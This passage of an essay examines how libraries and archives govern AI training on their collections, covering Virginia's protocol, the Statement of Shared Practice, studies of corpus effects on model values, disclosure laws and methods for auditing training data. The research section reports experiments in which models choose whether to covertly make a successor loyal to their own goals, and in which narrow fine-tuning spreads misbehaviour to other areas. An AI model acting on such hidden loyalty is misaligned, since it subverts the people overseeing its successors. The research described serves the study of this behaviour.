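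The company might instead propose a search tool. When a user asks how the mills trained children, the tool finds passages in the interviews and links to the recordings. The archive can approve this if it can remove its data and shut the system down, the answers cite their sources, the project serves research or the public, and staff handle sensitive interviews under existing rules. It would also add conditions, such as a ban on training and a date for deleting the company's copies.

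The archive also has to identify its interviews in enough detail to cite them. A proper citation gives the collection, the interview, the time in the recording, the archive's name and a link. An archive that has only a list of boxes can use the tool internally and for approved research, but it must identify each interview before opening the tool to the public.

Where the tool runs also matters. If the company hosts it, the answer to the first of the five questions may be yes, and the request would then count as training even if no training took place. Elsewhere, the toolkit allows a trusted partner to run such a system under contract. Its example of an easy approval for transcription is running OpenAI's Whisper model on the archive's own computers. Te Hiku's team had objected to Whisper because of how OpenAI obtained its Indigenous recordings. An archive could therefore protect its own interviews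 while using a model trained on other people's recordings.

The harder problem is that the company may lose interest. It offered free digitisation because it wanted training data, and a search tool for one archive is worth much less to it. The cassettes would then stay on the shelf, where magnetic tape slowly decays. The archive could therefore lose its only offer by setting boundaries, although Lo told the January audience that doing so "doesn't cost us anything".

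### The Statement of Shared Practice

If only one archive refuses a company, the company may go to a less scrupulous one. Lo therefore turned the protocol's ideas into a statement that other institutions could sign. The statement followed a session at the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) with participants from more than 42 institutions.

The *Statement of Shared Practice* contains six commitments. Two of them, sorting requests by type and keeping digitisation money separate from training rights, correspond to steps in the example above. Under the others, a signatory will:

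- find out whether a proposed system can trace its outputs to their sources, and whether anyone can remove the material;
- prefer retrieval;
- examine broad commercial training requests more strictly, with a presumption against approving them;
- contribute to a confidential ledger of the kinds of requests that institutions receive and the general terms on offer.

The presumption applies where provenance and real control are unrealistic, but no signatory has to refuse anything. The ledger leaves out prices, and the statement expressly disclaims any agreement to refuse to deal or to fix terms. Both precautions are probably meant to avoid trouble with competition law, but they also prevent signatories from bargaining together. Signatories can still learn whether a company has offered someone else a better kind of deal.

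According to UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice*, the founding signatories were twelve university libraries: Virginia, Duke, Florida, Florida State, Northwestern, Oklahoma State, Rice, Rochester, Tulane, Washington University in St. Louis, Wayne State and Wisconsin–Madison. The University of Tulsa also signed, according to its announcement *utulsa joins notable universities in signing statement of shared practice*, bringing the total to at least thirteen. UVA Library's *Joining Forces* reports that Lo wants archives and museums of every kind to join.

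Signing takes about a minute, there are no penalties, and an institution can leave at any time by written notice. The commitments began on 3 April 2026 and lapse after a year unless the participants renew them. They are due to meet by February 2027 to decide.

No decision on a request under the statement or the protocol appears to be public. The toolkit contains a completed log entry about Civil War letters, but only to show staff how to fill in the form. Since the ledger is confidential and its entries may be anonymous, signatories could have turned down several companies without outsiders knowing.

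The statement also does not change old contracts, such as the 2007 agreement with Google. Northwestern and Wisconsin–Madison belong to the group that signed it, and Google's rights to use their scans remain the same. Lo warns that if a scanning company keeps copies with no limits on later use, the library has settled the question of AI training without noticing, at the moment "the institution ships the boxes".

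### A test that no model can pass

The provenance test requires a trained model to trace its answers to particular items. Hansen's most direct objection is that if no model can do this, the requirement amounts to "a blanket prohibition". Hansen would welcome the adoption of the protocol's citation standard for retrieval systems. But because retrieval already solves the attribution problem, Hansen suspects that the drafters added the demand on training to block a use they dislike.

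Lo doesn't name Hansen in the essay but largely accepts the point. When an act cannot be undone, Lo writes, the standard "must be higher than what current capability can satisfy". An archive that cannot meet that standard should decline, and Lo regards such a refusal as the standard working properly.

Hansen is therefore right about what the rule does, for both archives and libraries. An archive would be more candid if it told companies that it does not currently allow general training. But it may have good reasons for such a ban, and the outcome of the dispute depends on them.

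Lo argues mainly from a distinction between access and stewardship. An archive should normally agree when a reader asks to see a document, but it must justify a permanent step of its own, such as disposing of a collection, before taking it. Lo treats training as stewardship because, once a model has been trained on a collection, the archive can no longer decide how the collection influences that model. The idea comes from conservation, where a good repair is one that a later conservator can undo.

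The comparison to repair is strained because a bad repair damages the letter, whereas training leaves it unchanged. Publication is also hard to reverse, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish training a model from publishing a book. Hansen observes that archives don't claim a right to "decommission" a historian's book if they later dislike how it used their papers.

Other differences matter more. A historian selects some letters, cites them and can answer questions about them, whereas a company copies the whole collection, and its model may repeat what it learned to millions of people, none of whom can find the source. Hansen replies that scholars also absorb facts whose origins they later forget, and that the useful place for a citation is in the answer a person reads. That is a good argument for combining a trained model with retrieval, but it does little to address the objection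 of someone who never agreed to the copying.

### Entrusted papers and published books

Consent is the strongest part of Lo's case. People give archives letters, diaries and recordings on stated conditions, and few of them could have foreseen AI training. As Lo describes it, the Society of American Archivists' code of ethics already requires members to get a community's express permission before reproducing material the community considers culturally sensitive. ARL's *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026) gives examples of the material at stake, including first-person accounts by prisoners and letters by enslaved people.

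Some creators now explicitly ask for protection from AI. Metz's *The Cost of Open by Default in the AI Era* describes a donor contract that requires the institution to guard an author's papers against use in AI training, in chatbots that imitate the author's voice, and in generating similar works. The institution may still use AI internally to read scans and write catalogue entries. An archive that signs such a contract has to treat AI developers differently from other users, whatever its views on open access.

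Hansen doesn't dispute any of this, and has advised on collections so sensitive that access alone could endanger living people. Hansen accepts restrictions that address a specific risk, and thinks archives should check whether AI has created new risks, such as identifying anonymous people. But Hansen objects to restricting a whole category of use across a whole collection. Under the protocol, a railway company's ledgers from 1925 could face the same default as an interview with an abuse survivor, because the rule depends on the technology as well as the material.

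This objection is partly right about archives. Interviews and family papers often justify a presumption against training, but routine business records given without conditions do not obviously need one. An archive could sort its collections by risk and apply the presumption only to material that involves a promise or a living person. The best practical defence of a blanket default is that sorting takes staff time, particularly for boxes that nobody has opened.

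Padilla took a similar view in the mailing-list thread on training requests, finding Hansen more persuasive than the protocol but wanting to keep exceptions for Indigenous data and oral histories. In the same thread, Ingrid Mason of the National Museum of Australia argued for more mediated access, in which an institution negotiates what it releases and to whom. Mediated access is routine for researchers who handle medical or commercial data. The museum is digitising a card catalogue with very sensitive First Nations information, and Mason thought it "fairly safe to say" that no technology company would ever receive it.

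Hansen's argument is much stronger for published books. An author who published a novel wanted strangers to read it, and the library made no private promise to the author when it bought a copy. Librarians have long refused to ask why someone wants a book. They don't turn away students who cite badly, and other people deal with plagiarism after it happens. Hansen would likewise leave deepfakes to the laws on fraud, defamation and publicity rights. Hansen also warns that a public university's decision to grant or deny access based on a user's purpose may conflict with free speech principles.

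Lo concedes most of this. The protocol leaves out circulating collections unless a library chooses to include them, and the statement excludes widely held published works. So Hansen's case against judging readers is largely a warning about what could happen if ordinary libraries copied rules that Lo wrote for archives. Lo has also softened the language. By April the core rule had become "no access without accountability", and the third pillar had changed from institutional control to "institutional stewardship". The published protocol Hansen criticised in March uses the earlier wording.

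### Who bears the cost of control

The protocol's forms place some restrictions on researchers, although Lo insists that it restricts what institutions do and that researchers and the public can go on reading, downloading and building on the material "without restriction". An academic who wants to use AI on archival material needs an approved data management plan, and the template agreement for researchers forbids AI training. A doctoral student who wanted to adapt a small model to read eighteenth-century handwriting, then share it with other archives, would need a separate review and a formal agreement, because the protocol treats a model that leaves the archive's control as external use.

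Hansen's complaint that such systems favour anyone with a legal department therefore applies to archives too, perhaps more strongly than to libraries. A student who cannot get a common book from one library can try another, but an archive may hold the only copy of a document. Virginia's rules don't clearly favour large companies, since they refuse general training by default to everyone. But a large company can afford to negotiate an exception, and the student probably can't. A short standard licence for small models trained on low-risk material would remove much of the burden of negotiating.

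The rules are also hard to reconcile with research libraries' decades-long fight against publishers' contracts that limit what scholars may do with licensed text. ARL has objected to such terms for at least 26 years. It cites a joint statement by library associations that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, in a post that also credits the Virginia protocol with starting "an important conversation". Hansen thinks libraries will struggle to persuade publishers to drop restrictions while adding their own. An archive can answer that it is keeping a promise to a donor, but that doesn't justify a restriction meant to earn money.

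The protocol allows an archive to seek fees, help with digitisation or, where its material gives a company a significant advantage, a share of revenue. Hansen thinks this creates a bad incentive. Material that anyone can download has no bargaining value, so an institution that hopes to sell training rights has a reason to keep its collection offline, and then scholars lose access too. Hansen would rather libraries built shared services designed for heavy users, as Wikimedia has done.

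Lo's own account of the protocol's reach makes the worry more plausible. Lo told the January audience that institutions can control only what is not yet digitised or open, and according to the toolkit, staff cannot stop a researcher from uploading a public scan to ChatGPT. No archive is known to have withdrawn a collection to bargain over it, so Hansen's prediction is untested. But donors are also adding to the pressure to close collections. Metz could find only two sure ways to honour the contract barring AI training: take the papers off the public internet or make every user accept legal terms.

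The bargaining objection succeeds mainly against archives, since a library has little to gain by holding back a common book.

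## Does text chosen by stewards change a model's values?

Lo and Hansen disagree about whether an archive should control how its papers influence a model. Their dispute doesn't settle how large that influence is, or whether it changes anything people would call values.

Some people use "values" to mean a model's attitudes, such as its answer when someone asks whether divorce is wrong. Others mean how well it covers different languages, places and subjects. A model with little information about Icelandic family life may give an Icelander an American answer without being biased against Iceland. AI safety researchers are often more interested in conduct, meaning what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it reports or hides its own mistake.

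Greg Leppert's remark that AI systems are only as diverse as their data is mainly about coverage, and libraries have a good case that their collections can improve it. Te Hiku's specialists taught their software the region's pronunciation with recordings they had chosen, and the Mímir models scored higher on Norwegian grammar after training on newspapers. Wilma van Wezenbeek's hope that libraries can influence "whose values" AI systems "carry" seems to extend to attitudes, and there is much less evidence that choosing the training text changes those.

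### From a corpus to an answer

In pretraining, a model learns which words tend to follow others. If a corpus contains many passages about married women who take paid work, and most of the writers disapproved, the model becomes more likely to produce disapproving words after such passages. But because a corpus has many authors, a base model can continue a text in the voice of a bishop or of a suffragette, depending on how the text begins.

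Post-training makes one character the default, usually a helpful assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character. Post-training starts from that mix and shifts it. The corpus therefore supplies the material for the assistant, and it may also make some changes in post-training easier than others.

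Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for a link between training text and political attitudes in three model families whose training data is public. They classified samples of the text by its stance on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, and asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. The stances of the text and the models correlated strongly, at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most of the base models already showed this pattern.

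A correlation between training text and a model's stances cannot show that the text caused them. Ceron and colleagues could examine post-training data for only one model family. That data leaned further left than the pretraining text, so both stages may have shifted the models' stances in the same direction.

### The share a library can supply

*Common Corpus* reports that Qwen 3, a family of Chinese models, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If added to a run of that size, Harvard's 242 billion tokens would make up about 0.7 percent of the total. Developers often train on good text more than once, and four passes through Harvard's books would come to 968 billion tokens, or about 2.6 percent of the enlarged run.

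| Text added to 36 trillion tokens | Tokens | Share of the enlarged run |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's books, once | 242 billion | 0.7% |
| Harvard's books, four times | 968 billion | 2.6% |
| All of HathiTrust, once (rough estimate) | 4.4 trillion | 11% |
| Boston's newspapers, once | 16.3 billion | 0.05% |
| Oxford's dissertations, once (rough estimate) | 80 million | 0.0002% |

Scanned text may influence a model less than its share of the training data would suggest. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. For the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine-read text reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine-read text raised this to 70 percent.

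However, a library's share of the text on a particular question often matters more than its share of the whole corpus. If the web part of a corpus has 60 million tokens in a small language and a national library adds 30 million, the addition is less than a millionth of the corpus but a third of the training text in that language. The same applies to rare topics, such as the history of one county. The web already has an enormous amount of text on questions like the morality of divorce, so the library's share of that text would be closer to its share of the whole corpus.

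The stage of training at which developers use a text also matters. Many save their best text for mid-training, which may take up the last tenth of the run. If all of Harvard's books went into a final stage of 3.6 trillion tokens, they would make up almost 7 percent of it. K2-V2's developers used the books at that stage, though they wanted long documents rather than text that would teach particular values.

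### What one percent did in an experiment

Tice and colleagues tested how much a small amount of text can change a model's behavior. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The models differed in the text about AI included in their training data.

The team trained one model on the unchanged text. For another, it used a list of terms to remove most writing about AI, replacing about 9 percent of the documents. Two more models got the unchanged text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents describing AI systems in tempting situations. These synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

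The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The team left the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices in covered scenarios | Bad choices in held-back scenarios |
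|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for base models, before post-training. They are good evidence that changing about 1 percent of the corpus can greatly alter a model's behavior, and that the change can carry over to situations the new text did not describe. Adding a little relevant text also had a larger effect than removing a lot of it. That should interest stewards, who tend to think of curation as deciding what to leave out.

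But the experiment tested a very favourable case. The team generated an average of about 2,800 examples of good behaviour for each covered scenario, all showing exactly the conduct it planned to measure. Harvard's books would make up a similar share of a large training run, but their subjects range from theology to drainage, and they contain almost nothing about AI assistants because most are over a century old. For the books to have the same kind of effect, a model would have to apply what it learned from the behaviour of people in them to how an AI assistant should behave. That may happen to some extent, but the team did not test this.

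Adding documents late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. In another version, Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. The late documents were less than a thousandth of all the text in training. After post-training, this model made the bad choice in 15.2 percent of cases, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on ten times as many such documents throughout. A library that wanted to influence a model's conduct would therefore do better to offer a small, well-chosen set for the end of training than to add millions of books at the start, though the developer would have to agree to use the set that way.

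### How much survives post-training

The effect of the corpus persisted after all of the models in that study went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. When also prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on unchanged text still made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text that showed AI behaving well.

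Surprisingly, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the model trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing such examples early in training may make it easier for later training to target that behaviour.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had a less encouraging result in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, where they tried to make an existing model with 8 billion parameters more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that treated animal welfare as part of good decision-making, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animals, the first copy scored 77 percent and the second 40 percent. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

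The amount of text may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents and adjusted only a small set of extra weights. Even the late addition in the other experiment used a hundred times as much text. The two studies also measured different values. The effects of a few thousand documents added to a finished model would plausibly fade more easily than those of billions of tokens in pretraining.

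The method of post-training matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They trained eleven copies of a model on different mixes of answers, from entirely one party's to entirely the other's, then tried to restore an even balance with more training.

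A second round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example answers, could restore the balance with a roughly even mix of answers from both sides, no matter how partisan the model had been. With an even mix, direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mix. The models' preferences came from earlier fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so these results are only a rough guide to what would happen to attitudes learned from library books.

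Post-training can also widen a small difference between models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose developers placed a desired character in the pretraining text. At the end of pretraining, they scored 2.8 points better than an ordinary model on a test of risky behaviour. The gap grew to 18.2 points after post-training that referred to the same character. A library's influence could likewise depend on whether the developer's post-training draws on what the model learned from the library's books.

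Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave in other areas too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment with artificial data in which the pretraining mix affected how often this happened. On the hardest task, the rate of misbehaviour in other areas rose from about 7 to 15 percent as one type of example went from a third of the pretraining data to all of it. On the easiest task, the mix hardly mattered. So two models could give the same answers today but react differently to later training because their pretraining data differed.

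None of these experiments reproduces the post-training of a leading commercial model. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which is now standard, and lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure how much the results varied by chance. Commercial developers also work hard to shape their models' attitudes on contested questions, so I expect a library's influence to fade first on those.

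### Models that learned only from old text

Training a model only on library books would be the most direct way to find out what attitudes they contain. The closest example is TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained almost entirely on Harvard's books (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They tested its language skills and knowledge of events, not its moral views, but they warn that it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview" and may produce offensive text.

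*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a set of small models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of the models continued in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller one produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and made up contradictory numbers. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. In these samples, the models' prejudice appeared only when the prompt raised the subject.

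In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested how people today react to the moral verdicts of talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support the household, and collected a typical completion of each from talkie and from GPT-5.5. The 12 questions are not a representative sample of moral questions, because the team picked them from about 420 candidates partly for their relevance in both periods.

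Next, 240 participants each talked to one of the two models and tried to predict its verdicts. Before the conversation, both groups thought that people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do now. The talkie group lowered its rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group lowered its rating only from 5.54 to 5.39. Many in the talkie group asked the model about women, race and homosexuality, and some pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups.

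The two models differ in size, ability and post-training as well as in the age of their text. Modern influence also entered talkie through its post-training. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour, and an earlier version wrote in lists after this training. Luo's team avoided this by allowing only answers built from the words of old source passages, though a few modern facts still got into TypewriterLM. These included the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because Harvard's catalogue can date a journal by its first issue, which let some later volumes past the filter.

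Old text also doesn't give a model the outlook of one particular year. According to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, talkie may name Herbert Hoover as the current US president, but it has also named James Buchanan and expected Abraham Lincoln to succeed him. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that talkie matched the style of a given decade only moderately well, and that the GPT-5 models did better.

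Models whose training text ends at different dates would make it easier to separate the effect of period from everything else. Economic historians have built a family of such models, Ranke-4B, with end dates between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe a workshop they held in Zurich for researchers in this new field.

These models show that a model trained only on old text will reproduce the old attitudes in it. The same books would make up a percent or two of a commercial model's corpus, which would also include a vast amount of modern writing that contradicts them.

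### Whether library text is more balanced

Supporters sometimes hope that library books will correct the political slant of the web. By at least one measure, the web leans left. Ceron and colleagues found between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the pretraining data they sampled. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for Harvard's books, and today's political labels would fit a book from 1880 badly.

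The books are unlikely to be balanced. As Yakura and colleagues point out, people who could write, publish and have their work preserved were never a fair sample of the population. Libraries then chose among the published books, and university libraries bought what their scholars wanted. Luo's team describes its corpus as centred on the United States and Britain, with other English-speaking regions missing.

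Scanning narrowed the selection further. Google's contract with Michigan left out special collections, where a library is likely to keep the letters of people who never published a book. Copyright then removed most of the more recent books. American libraries can freely release books published through 1930, so an open collection of books has very little by the generations that ended colonial rule or won civil rights.

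National libraries can do better on some of these points. Legal deposit makes their collections depend less on librarians' taste, and Norway's agreement covers newspaper text that is at least a year old. HathiTrust also has many newer books, though it plans to offer them only to noncommercial users. Even a complete collection of published work would leave out people who had no access to a publisher, some of whom now write on the web.

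Adding variety to training data is a better reason to use library text than adding balance. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining corpora they studied had very similar political stances, even though the three model families shared no training data. If so, filtering the web differently may change little. Library text comes from other sources. *Common Corpus* compared its collection, which includes a great deal of library text, with the thousand largest sites in a popular web corpus and found that less than 2 percent of the pages overlapped.

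A varied collection of old text includes prejudiced passages, and people who work with such text disagree about what to do with them. The *Common Corpus* team filtered toxic passages from its public-domain text. Harvard kept such passages in its collection and added a warning. The Polish models' developers argue that suppressing prejudiced output would make the models less useful to historians. For a general assistant, the surprising result with badly behaved AI suggests that removing every ugly passage may not be the safest choice, because a model may need some examples of what to avoid. It is still unclear whether that holds for a century of racism and sexism.

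### The missing comparison

No controlled study has compared how text from stewards and text from the web affect a model's values. The Mímir project came close, but it measured fairness only as part of a combined score.

The easiest next step would be to put the 12 moral questions to both talkie and its "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues trained on web text with the same design and the same amount of computation. So far they have compared the two models only on abilities such as language and arithmetic. Comparing their moral answers would remove most of the differences that complicate the comparison with GPT-5.5, and Yakura and colleagues recommend a similar experiment. However, it would still compare 1930 with the present more than libraries with the web.

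To isolate the effect of the steward's choice, researchers would need to train one model on a corpus and another on a copy with about 1 percent replaced by library text, matched as closely as possible to the original text in date, language and subject. They would then give both models the same post-training and compare their attitudes and conduct. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, which a public computing centre could provide. For general moral questions, the most likely result at that share is probably no measurable difference. An effect would be much more likely to show up in a small language or on a neglected subject.

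## Does a steward make anyone more accountable?

Even if a library's books don't change a model's values, the library's involvement could make it easier to find out what the model was trained on. A developer can be accountable to outsiders for what it trained on, and a steward to the authors, donors, communities and readers for whom it keeps a collection. One kind of accountability can improve while the other gets worse. For example, a library with a confidential contract may know exactly what a company is doing with its scans, while the library's readers know less than before.

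### How the cases compare

| Case | Who decides | Are the terms public? | Who can object | Can permission end? | Can compliance be checked? | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's book contracts | Google and each library | A few contracts are | Authors, by suing | Google's limits can outlast the contract | Michigan cannot inspect Google's use | Google for scanning, libraries for their own use |
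| Norway's newspapers | National library and Kopinor | Yes, including the price | Publishers | For future training only | Yes, the library does the training | The library |
| Harvard's books | Institutional Data Initiative | Terms are, commercial requests are not | Few people, as US copyright has expired | For new users, but copies remain | Mainly if developers name the dataset | Harvard |
| HathiTrust | A board that libraries elect | Access rules are | Member libraries, by voting | A secure system could cut users off | Staff check results from the research centre | HathiTrust |
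| Oxford and OpenAI | Library and university | Policy is, contract is not | Staff, internally | Unknown | Unknown | Shared, under the library's policy |
| Virginia's protocol | Head of the archive, with lawyers | Rules are, the ledger is not | Donors and communities | For new uses | Only if outputs can be traced | The archive |
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku and each recording's guardian | Licence is | Guardians and language specialists | Te Hiku can hold back its own models | Yes, Te Hiku does the training | Te Hiku, to five tribes |
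| Choral recordings | Serpentine, after consulting singers | Licence is | Singers, through their agreement | Users must delete copies but not models | Untested | Serpentine's company |

Objections have clearly changed a model in two of these cases. Norway's researchers trained replacement models after newspaper publishers withdrew their text, and Te Hiku's specialists stopped a release. In both cases, the steward was also the developer, so it could see the training data and test the resulting model. There is no public example of a steward's audit, refusal or withdrawal changing what a large commercial developer did.

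Public institutions can bring some accountability that companies lack, because freedom of information laws often apply to them. The British Library's contract with Google became public under such a law. British universities are also subject to these laws, although they can withhold some commercially sensitive terms. Private universities such as Harvard generally have no such duty.

Rights-holders and donors have the clearest ways to object. Readers have few, and so do people who appear in a text, such as a witness named in an old court report. The steward is also likely to be blamed for decisions it cannot control. At Oxford, for example, OpenAI chose what to train, but the library's reputation was at risk.

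### What the law requires without a steward

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission provides a template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must use the template, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

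The form sorts data by source. For scraped text, a large developer lists the top tenth of web domains by the amount of content it took from them. It names public datasets that are large compared with the others it used. For text licensed from rights-holders, it mainly has to disclose that it has licences and what kinds of data they cover.

A library collection could therefore go unmentioned. Harvard's books might make up too little of a commercial corpus for the developer to have to name them, and a general description could cover scans that a library supplied privately.

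Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2025. According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, the Commission's AI Office gained the power in August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and request changes. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on sale when the duty began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*. Enforcement is too new to show how much detail the AI Office will require.

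California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A novelist might learn that a developer used a certain dataset and when it collected the data, but would still have to find out whether the dataset contained their novel.

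Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also argues that the law violates its free speech rights. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI, but Loring (2026) stresses that this ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

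The Knight Institute filed a brief in support of transparency, arguing that large technology companies "gatekeep" information about how they build their systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply with AB 2013. Lawfare notes that if xAI wins, other transparency laws could also be at risk. Contracts would then matter more, because a company that wants a library's text can agree to disclosures that a legislature might be unable to require.

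Britain has no comparable disclosure law. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that greater transparency would help rights-holders, and most respondents to its consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources. But the government proposes only to develop best practice with industry and watch how other countries' rules work, which may inform later legislation. It also dropped its earlier preference for a broad copyright exception that would have let developers train on works unless their owners opted out. The government found the effects of licensing deals hard to assess because little information about them is public. British libraries could help to fill that gap by publishing their own contracts.

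### What a library's records add

California's legislature has considered a stronger bill, AB 412, that would require developers to list every copyrighted work they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the bill requires information that often does not exist. A web page may not identify its author, and the person who posted a text may not own it.

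This objection is much weaker for library books, because cataloguers have usually recorded the title, author and date, and HathiTrust's reviewers have checked the copyright status of many volumes. If a developer names Harvard's dataset in its summary, anyone can use the library's catalogue to look up which books the dataset contains, with no extra work from the developer.

The developer still has to name the dataset. Even then, the catalogue shows only what the library released, and the developer may have filtered out half the books before training. The developer would have to keep a list of the items that remained after filtering for the record to be complete.

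A library could publish a register of every bulk delivery without waiting for a new law or a developer's cooperation. The register would list each delivery's collection, recipient, date and permitted uses, including whether the recipient may train a model. Donors cannot use Virginia's confidential ledger to find out where a recording went. Norway comes closest to such a register because its library has published its newspaper contract and named the models that use the text.

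### Checking whether a model used a text

Disclosure is less useful if nobody can catch a false or incomplete statement. The most direct check is an audit under the contract. The library keeps a digital fingerprint of every page it supplies, and an auditor looks for matches in the company's stored training data. Exact fingerprints would miss pages the company had cleaned, so the auditor would need approximate ones, like those Harvard's team used to find repeated pages.

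An audit is fairly reliable if the company hands over all its data, but a dishonest company could leave some out. Repeating parts of the training, as Chan and colleagues propose, would make omitting data harder, at considerable expense. A lawsuit can also force a company to produce documents, which is how Anthropic's plans for buying and scanning books became public. But few libraries could afford to sue over a small collection.

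An outsider without access to the company's files can test the model for memorised text by giving it the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. A long match is strong evidence that the model learned the passage from somewhere, unless the words are easy to guess, but it does not show which copy the model learned from. Text from *Pride and Prejudice* could have come from thousands of copies. If the passage is from a county history that survives in one library and has never been online, a match would point to that library's scan, though the developer might have got the scan from someone else.

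Finding no match proves little, because models do not memorise most of what they read. If a model has memorised a share *p* of a collection's passages, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each test has a 1 percent chance of success, 20 tests have an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 tests have a 95 percent chance. But models memorise repeated text much more readily, and a rare letter may appear in a corpus only once, so the chance per test may be much lower. If it is 0.01 percent, 300 tests have only a 3 percent chance of at least one success. Many developers also train chatbots not to recite long passages, so a chatbot might not reproduce a memorised text even when the tester asks for it.

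A more sensitive test measures how well the model predicts a text, since training on a passage usually makes that passage easier for the model to predict. But some texts are easy to predict anyway. A model may predict a formulaic business letter that wasn't in its training data better than a poem that was, so the test is weak evidence of whether the model was trained on any single document.

A library can make this test much stronger by holding back a random sample of pages before it delivers the rest. Suppose it has 100,000 unpublished pages and holds back 5,000. After the company releases a model, the library compares how well the model predicts the two groups. Because the pages were divided at random, a difference too large to be chance would suggest that the company trained on the pages it received. Nobody could run this comparison as cleanly on text already on the web, because the developer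 might also have had any comparable pages.

The method requires the library to keep the held-back pages private, which conflicts with promises like Boston's to publish everything. The library also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which many commercial services do not provide. Training on a page only once may also affect the model too little to detect.

Alternatively, the library could plant a marker, much like the secret phrases Chan and colleagues proposed. It would choose one of 1,000 random strings and include it in the files. If the finished model predicts that string better than the other 999, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 1,000. An archivist would rightly object to putting invented words in a historical letter, so the string would have to go in something like a scanning note, which a developer's cleaning software might delete.

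Attribution methods are no help without access to the developer's files, so testing alone would be unlikely to catch a developer that misused a small collection. For material an archive has promised to protect, a right to inspect the developer's records is more useful than the developer's commitment not to train on it.

### Political pressure on stewards

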